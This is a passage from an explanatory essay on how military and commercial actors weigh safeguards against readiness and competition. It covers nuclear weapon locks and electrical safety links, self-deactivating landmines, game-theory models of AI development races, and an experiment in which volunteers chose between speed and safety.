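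Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locking them until officials had considered a feasibility report.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the missiles' unlocking code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

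Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the eight switches on the launch panel normally stand at zero, and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with their orders. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a row of zeros that everybody knows counts as a code. Blair has the better evidence on the practical question of whether crews could unlock the missiles themselves. Before 1977 they already had everything they needed to do so, and the main protection was the rule that two people must be present and watching each other.

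The Air Force accepted the safeguard once it made the missile force cheaper to run. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant each crew would go on alert more often. To give them some relief, the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That undermined the two-person rule, so the command needed a real lock to replace it.

External codes came even later to submarines. The 1990 panel noted that a crew needed an order from outside to launch its missiles, but did not need any outside information to physically unlock them. The Pentagon's current handbook lists an external code for submarines too.

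### Keeping stray electricity from the detonators

A coded lock does little to prevent an accidental detonation in a burning aircraft, where heat can damage wiring and send current along unintended paths. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Flights with loaded bombers continued, and two more crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. Neither of the later crashes caused a nuclear explosion, but in both the conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium.

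By 1972 Sandia had a general solution. Engineers enclose the parts essential to detonation in a barrier against stray electricity and put two gates in it. One gate responds to a signal that a person must enter, and the other to the motion of the weapon's proper flight. Engineers also make an essential component deliberately fragile, so that a severe fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the gates. Tests suggested that one gate would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

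1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is Walske's limit for accidents. The calculation holds only if no single flaw can defeat both gates.

The 1990 panel called the system "relatively simple and inexpensive". The Air Force received its first bombs with the system in 1977 and promptly bypassed part of it on some of those bombs. They were carried on alert in Europe by ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send the required human signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should enter the signal on the ground at the last practical moment. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case. A protection that its user can bypass is not a fundamental safeguard, and using the switch left the bombs on peacetime alert without one of their two protections.

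Other Pentagon officials accepted lower readiness for the sake of safety. In 1972 Walske refused to let the Army apply a looser accident standard to a missile-defence system that was under great pressure to meet its schedule. He ordered a special review, which found that a single electrical fault could have fired the launch circuits of one missile. The Army corrected the fault. Because it could not fix other weaknesses in time, it agreed to leave the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo, although this made operations harder.

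#### The fight over older bombs

Thousands of older weapons had no such protection. Robert Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, concluded that bombs on alert aircraft were a serious risk. Some Sandia managers were the first to object. They argued that refitting old bombs would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and would take money from the new designs that were going to replace those bombs anyway.

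Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government about the concern in November 1974. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over ten years and replacing four others. Until then, he wanted aircraft to carry them on alert only where national security absolutely required it. Stevens described the response as mostly delay disguised as requests for further study.

Sandia's staff showed visiting senior officials burned circuit boards to demonstrate what fire did to a weapon's wiring. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, was among the angriest. Burr quotes him as saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Cotter had promoted both safety switches and coded locks when he worked at Sandia. His later reaction suggests that an official's job affects how he views safeguards, though he may also have judged these particular risks differently.

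In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. Some were SRAM-A missiles, which lacked the new electrical protection. The Air Force kept SRAM-As on alert bombers until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had them removed after newspapers reported the danger. By then Sandia's staff had briefed about 5,000 people on it.

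### The Drell panel and the Trident warhead

Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the whole nuclear stockpile. In their December 1990 report, they praised the military's record because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but they found that only 52 percent of the weapons had modern electrical protection. An earlier presidential task group had been distressed that engineers identified remedies in 1973 but nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. Drell's panel found that the programme for improving old weapons had given priority to building new ones.

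The panel also criticised the lack of independence in safety checks. The armed service that used a weapon chaired both standing groups concerned with its safety, and most members reported to that service. Officers who raised an awkward problem could harm their careers. By contrast, a company that wanted to run a nuclear power station needed a licence from a separate body.

Only a quarter of the stockpile had a safer kind of conventional explosive. Every warhead contains conventional explosive, and if a crash or fire sets it off, it can spread plutonium over roughly 100 square kilometres downwind even without a nuclear explosion. The safer kind is much harder to set off by accident, but it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

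That extra weight decided the design of the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the Navy could have had the safer explosive by accepting one of these losses:

- a modest reduction in the power of each warhead
- perhaps 10 percent less range
- seven warheads on a fully loaded missile instead of eight

The Navy overruled the safety experts and chose the conventional explosive. Supporters of this choice judged the safety gain from the alternative to be almost insignificant, because submarine bases are isolated and crews handle the missiles carefully. The Navy also fueled the missile's third stage, which the warheads surround, with a propellant that can detonate. A propellant far harder to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

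An accident during loading would have threatened the Navy's sailors first, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported warnings that it could also devastate communities near the bases in Washington state and Georgia. Cheney replied that the W88 was "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". His defence relied on procedure, but the Navy's standard practice was to attach the warheads before loading the missile. Attaching them afterwards would have removed the loading hazard.

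The panel asked for a review that would weigh the risk against the expense and delay of a redesign, but did not demand the redesign itself. According to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a summary by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, weapon retirements and changes in handling had dealt with most of the panel's concerns by 1995, and Drell himself no longer thought a redesign worthwhile. When the government refurbished the W88 in the 2020s, it replaced the ageing conventional explosive with new conventional explosive.

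### Mines that switch themselves off

Landmines are a harder test than nuclear weapons of whether a military will protect strangers. They mostly hurt civilians in other countries, often years after the army that laid them has left, whereas a nuclear accident at a base would mainly harm the weapon's owners and their neighbours.

In 1996 governments amended an international protocol on mines to limit how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft stay dangerous. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 intact after 30 days, as long as no more than 10 still work after 120 days. Farmers cannot tell which ones still work, so they have to treat every mine as live until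 somebody clears the field.

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's tests had suggested that about a dozen, or one in 10,000, would fail to destroy themselves. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that contractors clearing just one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand of these mines. Some may never have armed, and most presumably had dead batteries, so the count probably overstates how many were still live. Even so, the self-destruct mechanism failed far more often in the field than in tests. Several thousand failures would still have met the protocol's 10 percent limit.

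The United States has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. In 2004 it decided that after 2010 it would no longer use mines that stay active indefinitely. Its rules on where troops may use self-deactivating mines have changed much more often. President Obama confined anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the limit removed again in December 2025 but kept the requirement that mines switch themselves off. A new administration can reverse the limit on location with a memo because it only restricts how mines are used, whereas the timer is built into the mine.

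The timer makes mines safer for local people, but armies also have a selfish reason to like it. Advancing troops may need to cross their own minefields, and the same auditors reported that some American commanders in the Gulf had been reluctant to use mines for fear of slowing or injuring their own soldiers.

### Readiness, control and delay

The effect of safeguards on fighting power explains the Navy's decision on the W88 well. The Navy refused a safeguard that would have required it to give up range, explosive power or a warhead. This effect also helps explain why self-deactivating mines were relatively easy to accept, since they help the army that lays them.

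The Air Force was slow to add electrical protection to older bombs, even though the protection was cheap and took little away from a weapon's performance. Its own crews were among the people at greatest risk, so indifference to strangers cannot fully explain the delay. Refitting old bombs also competed with buying new ones, and it required officials to admit that weapons they had already approved were unsafe.

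The United States put coded locks first on nuclear weapons in Europe, where it feared that allied pilots or local commanders might use them without authorisation, then on Minuteman missiles, and last on submarines. The locks' main purpose was to keep control of the weapons with the President, although they also protected anyone whom an unauthorised launch would have killed.

Sawyer's statement about military funders is therefore too strong. The government paid for all of these safeguards, and some military officials fought for them. But the service that used the weapon seldom proposed a safeguard first, and it tended to accept one readily only when it also gained something from it. Otherwise a laboratory, a president, Congress or the press had to apply pressure, and for the SRAM-A missile that took nearly sixteen years from Fowler's letter.

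## Economic models of safety under competition

The Navy turned down a safer explosive for its Trident warhead to protect range and explosive power, whereas a company in a competitive market usually turns down a safeguard to protect its chance of beating a rival. Economists model the company's choice as a game, in which they write down each player's options and payoffs and work out what a self-interested player would do.

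### A worked example

In a simple model with illustrative numbers, two firms are developing the same kind of AI system, and the firm that wins the market earns a prize of 100. Each firm can either be careful or hurry by cutting tests and leaving out safeguards. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 70 percent and its rival's falls to 30 percent.

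Each careful firm adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and each hurried firm adds 10. A disaster costs each firm 100, whichever firm caused it, and costs outsiders 1,000.

If both firms are careful, the chance of a disaster is 4 percent, and each firm expects

0.50 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = 46

If one firm hurries, the chance of a disaster is 12 percent. The hurried firm's expected payoff is 70 − 12 = 58, and the careful firm's is 30 − 12 = 18. If both hurry, the chance is 20 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 50 − 20 = 30.

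A firm therefore does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 58 instead of 46 if the rival doesn't hurry, and 30 instead of 18 if the rival does. Both firms hurry and get 30 each, though each would have got 46 if neither had hurried. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders fare far worse, because their expected loss rises from 40 to 200.

A firm that switches from careful to hurried gains 20 from its better chance of winning and loses 8 from the extra risk, for a net gain of 12. Its rival also loses 28 and outsiders lose 80 because of the switch, but the firm has no financial reason to count those losses.

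### Liability and its limits

Suppose a court makes each firm pay for the outside harm it adds. A careful firm expects to pay 2 percent of 1,000, or 20, and a hurried firm expects to pay 100. The table gives each firm's expected payoff under no liability, full liability, and a law that caps a firm's payment at 100 per disaster.

| Rule | Both careful | Hurries alone | Careful alone | Both hurry |
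|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 46 | 58 | 18 | 30 |
| Full liability | 26 | −42 | −2 | −70 |
| Payment capped at 100 | 44 | 48 | 16 | 20 |

Under full liability, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 26 instead of −42 in one case, and −2 instead of −70 in the other. Hurrying is still allowed, but a firm that hurries must now pay for the 80 in harm it adds to outsiders.

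Full liability leaves each firm with 26, less than the 30 it expected when both were hurrying. A rule requiring both firms to be careful would leave each with 46. So self-interested firms in this game would welcome a safety rule that bound them both but oppose full liability. That complicates Sawyer's claim that businesses resist safeguards outsiders try to impose, because their attitude could depend on who pays.

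With the cap, hurrying adds only 8 to a firm's expected bill, less than the 12 it gains, so both firms hurry again. The cap would have to be above 150 to stop them, because 8 percent of 150 is 12. The nuclear industry's liability cap was similarly low compared with the possible damage, but reactor owners also needed a licence, so liability was never their only reason to be careful.

Even without a legal cap, a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the firms in the example have assets of 100 each, bankruptcy has the same effect as the cap. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer can tell careful firms from hurried ones and charge the careful ones less.

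Courts also have to work out who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded that it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full details of how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the businesses that build applications on it, and the users. If the court in the example could not tell which firm had caused a disaster and split the bill equally, a firm that hurried would pay for only half of the harm it added. That would still deter it in this example, but the deterrent shrinks as more firms share the bill.

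### Racing to be first

The worked example assumes a fixed gain to a firm from hurrying. Researchers have built formal models of an AI race to explain what makes that gain large or small. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented an early and influential one.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

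A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

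s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60 percent for five. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

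Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent when teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, as does a leader who learns that a rival is close behind. Adding teams also increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. More teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

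#### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model to reach a similar conclusion about the number of competing firms. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

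Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that competing companies might cut safety until winning was barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that above a critical market size, firms go further and keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

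Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in markets with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. The paper also argues that a company may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure to keep up. In the worked example, such a rule raises each firm's payoff from 30 to 46.

#### Firms that watch each other

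Firms in these models decide only once, but real firms can see what a rival does and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore studies two firms that can change speed at any moment.

Each firm can advance its technology at a top speed of 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a slower, steady rate, g. The firms face no danger while the leader's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that is "racing" always advances at top speed, while two firms that are "pacing" together advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

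A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one paces while the other races on, the slower firm gives up (1 − g)α, which is more. The outcome depends on how these amounts compare with λ, a summary measure of the disaster risk that racing creates:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
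- If λ is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, where both firms would earn more by pacing. A leader that slows down for a rival that never slows gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the leader racing, but it would pace if it expected the rival to slow down too. Between these boundaries, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, so a credible promise could do a lot of good.

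Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, while hidden progress makes it harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm developing a model internally and its rival being able to see it. During that delay, a cheating firm can race unseen and build a lasting lead before the rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, but when the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

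This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information is dangerous, but the two models differ in what firms can do with it. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong everyone is and then make a single irreversible choice, so the information can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can catch a cheat and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Real AI companies can respond to each other, so the case for openness looks stronger to me than the case for secrecy, though a company that learns it is behind may still take more risks.

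#### Putting months on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition between labs speeds up AI development. The model covers three AI labs during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems at each level.

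Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a "cumulative hazard", from which one can calculate the probability of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces this hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much a lab prefers money sooner. Multiplying r by N accounts for the fact that each lab ignores the loss its own risk imposes on the others. The rest of the formula is the gain from beating rivals. It depends on κ, how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and on π, the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to

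3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

In the model, labs bound by a common rule cannot take the prize from one another, and together they consider the full danger to the industry. They accept a month's delay if it reduces the risk by 0.0025, whereas racing labs require a reduction 33 times as large. Racing labs therefore finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

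The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the model's labs would race at the scenario's speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, but it is not evidence that they do.

The results also depend on the assumed risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, and Gan's formula for arrival dates implies a takeoff period of about 48 months instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the risk from AI have been 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable, but the exact number is still a matter of judgment.

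Within the 75 percent scenario, Gan compares several remedies:

- With two labs instead of three, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four labs, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81 percent.
- If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring.
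- If every lab has to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs respond by racing harder. The risk falls to about 54 percent.
- If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace.

In practice, publication comes late, leaves things out, and helps foreign competitors. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. Gan is less hopeful about restraint by a single company than Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, who expect that if one firm convincingly promises to slow down, the others will too.

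### When safety earns money

All these models assume a race in which safety slows a firm down and speed wins the prize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead models an ordinary market, in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. Its example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

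Tsoy writes an agency's cost of serving each customer as

c = a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents add before extra safety training, n is the amount of safety data, and β is how quickly training helps. To take some illustrative numbers, let a = 50, b = 10 and β = 0.5. With 100 training examples the cost is 51, and with 10,000 it is 50.1. So the early examples are worth far more than the later ones.

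A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It ignores the rivals' losses, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' joint profit. With three agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each will aim for about 40 percent more safety data. Taking business from rivals makes Gan's labs dangerous because they do it by being fast rather than safe.

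Adding competitors does not always improve safety, because each agency then has fewer sales and less to gain from preventing accidents. Tsoy makes a narrower comparison, between competing firms and firms that coordinate their spending.

The model's provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider bargains over fees with each agency separately and captures only part of the benefit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but they cannot arrange this through separate bargaining. The provider may therefore spend too little on safety training, although it controls the part of the system that every agency shares.

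Minimum safety standards and fines raise safety spending in Tsoy's model. They also reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies not to use AI. Subsidies avoid that problem but use public money.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It assumes that a business using AI loses reputation or faces penalties when the AI causes accidents. Where that is true, we should expect competition to encourage safety, much as it did among carmakers once buyers could compare crash ratings.

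Companies may also protect their shared reputation. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought AI developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because the public and regulators would turn against all of them. The respondent proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. American nuclear operators policed one another after the Three Mile Island accident, but they already had licences and a common regulator, whereas AI developers would start with less oversight.

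### Private loss and external harm

The models' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about what a firm gains by neglecting safety and what it loses in an accident.

| Model | What a firm gains by neglecting safety | What an accident costs the firm | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A better chance of building the first AI | The value of a successful AI | Usually harmful |
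| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A better chance of reaching AGI first | A catastrophe that hits every firm | Harmful |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A lead over its rival | All future profit | Harmful at low risk, but firms can restrain each other at higher risk |
| Gan | Better odds of winning the prize | Its whole stake in the industry | Harmful |
| Tsoy | Lower training costs | Lost reputation or penalties | Often helpful among firms using a model, but the provider may underinvest |

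In the worked example, a firm loses 100 in a disaster. If it lost more than 250, the extra risk from hurrying would outweigh the better chance of winning, and the firm would be careful without any law. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, where the firm's own loss is large enough to slow it down even against a rival that races. Tsoy's travel agencies also bear the cost of their accidents, and preventing accidents helps them win customers.

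A firm has reason to neglect safety when its own loss would be small compared with the gain from hurrying, however large the loss to others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that help people create fake intimate images of others without consent. The victim is neither the maker nor the customer. They note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread widely, take a long time to appear or are hard to trace.

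Even the cooperative outcomes in the race models can fall short of what outsiders would want. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. Gan's common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff. Including the harm to outsiders would favour going even slower than 69 months, while including what customers lose by waiting for better AI would favour going faster. Gan does not try to work out which effect is larger.

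If this reasoning is right, companies will voluntarily build in protections that their customers notice and value, but will be slower to add those that protect only people other than their customers, particularly if rivals leave them out. This claim is narrower and more plausible than Sawyer's.

### Rival states

A company that loses a market can usually find another, but a government may regard a rival's victory as disastrous in itself. If each player in the worked example also loses 100 when the other wins, the gain from hurrying rises from 12 to 32, because a higher chance of winning also means a lower chance of that loss. A player would now be careful only if its own loss from a disaster exceeded 500, rather than 250. Courts also could not make a powerful state pay for the harm to outsiders.

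Armstrong's e measures the same thing, which is why more enmity means less safety in that model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further by defining a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses by this measure, so the result is a race with as little safety as possible. But the formula has no term for disaster, so this conclusion follows largely from how security is defined.

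Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the disaster back. They model two states that can race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work, or pause. Racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how much losing control of the AI would cost compared with the value of a safe win. There are four possible situations:

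- Both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause while the other races, so everything depends on trust.
- The leader pauses and the state that is behind races to catch up.
- Both pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing makes no sense for either of them.

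*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which fits the third situation. Mutual restraint becomes more likely as the winner's advantage shrinks or the perceived harm of losing control grows. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but public opinion polls are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

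*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes in its model that being overpowered by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, because a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting this assumption could make a state somewhat more tempted to break an agreement to hold back, particularly if the chance of catastrophe is low, since losing the race would no longer be the worst outcome.

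Other writers disagree about what states should conclude. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 percent if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Tan's *The Suicide Region* asks why the United States and China are spending faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a state's interest, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. The main question is how much a state would gain by winning, which nobody has a good way to measure in advance.

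### Assumptions and evidence

None of these models is evidence that a particular company has left out a workable safeguard. Their results depend on assumed values for the chance of disaster, the size of the prize and how much safety slows development, and different values can reverse them. Gan describes the paper's numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk.

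In most of the models, safety is also a quantity that a firm can increase by spending time or money. A fundamental safeguard is a specific protection in a specific machine, and it may cost almost nothing or even help sales, as reactor containment did. A model in which safety always slows a firm down would not account for such a safeguard. These models also leave out employees who refuse to do dangerous work and executives who care about something besides profit.

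*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Researchers therefore have to establish the effects of competition in each setting they study.

Evidence from real settings is still thin. Bengio and colleagues accept that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, and that governments may face the same trade-off when they think other countries are doing less. They also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. This is partly because too few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems for anyone to tell how consistently companies apply the measures or how much harm they prevent.

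## Experiments on choosing speed over safety

In economic models of a race, each player works out the best move and makes it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, so economists also run small contests with volunteers and real money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment of this kind on AI development in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished.

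### How the race worked

Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half.

Unsafe choices also paid more straight away. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. A point was worth 2p.

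The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied.

A winner could still lose everything they had earned in the race to a "setback". The chance of one was

cap × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

The cap was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

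Here is an invented race between two players, Ana and Ben, under the 60 percent cap. The steps and points are running totals.

| Round | Ana's choice | Ben's choice | Ana's steps | Ben's steps | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
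| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

If the race ends there, Ana wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. She chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so her chance of a setback is 60% × 3/5 = 36%, and her expected score is about 69 points, or £1.39. Ben keeps his 6.6 points, worth 13p, and his two Unsafe choices carry no risk of a setback because he lost.

Ana's choice in round four decided the race. If she had chosen Safe and everything else had stayed the same, the players would have tied. She would have had 57 points and a 24 percent chance of losing them, which averages out to about 43 points.

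A small lead is worth having even under the 90 percent cap. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does will win with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe and tie.

Under the 10 percent cap, the players did not face a dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. Such a pair could expect 27 points each under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap.

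### The planned tests

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses and how they would test them. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. To measure that attitude, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

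The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time under the 60 percent cap and 56.4 percent under the 90 percent cap. The gamble people picked did not predict how they raced. With about 240 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it found no evidence of one.

The researchers added the 10 percent cap later, after people behaved differently from what the original model had predicted. The group with that cap chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Comparing it with the 60 percent group is shaky because the two groups took part on different dates and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality and the pairing of players, the difference between the caps is not statistically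 significant.

### Patterns found afterwards

The researchers' other findings are exploratory, meaning that they looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Such findings deserve less weight because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will eventually find a pattern by luck. If someone runs 20 independent tests where no real effect exists, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. Exploratory findings are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment.

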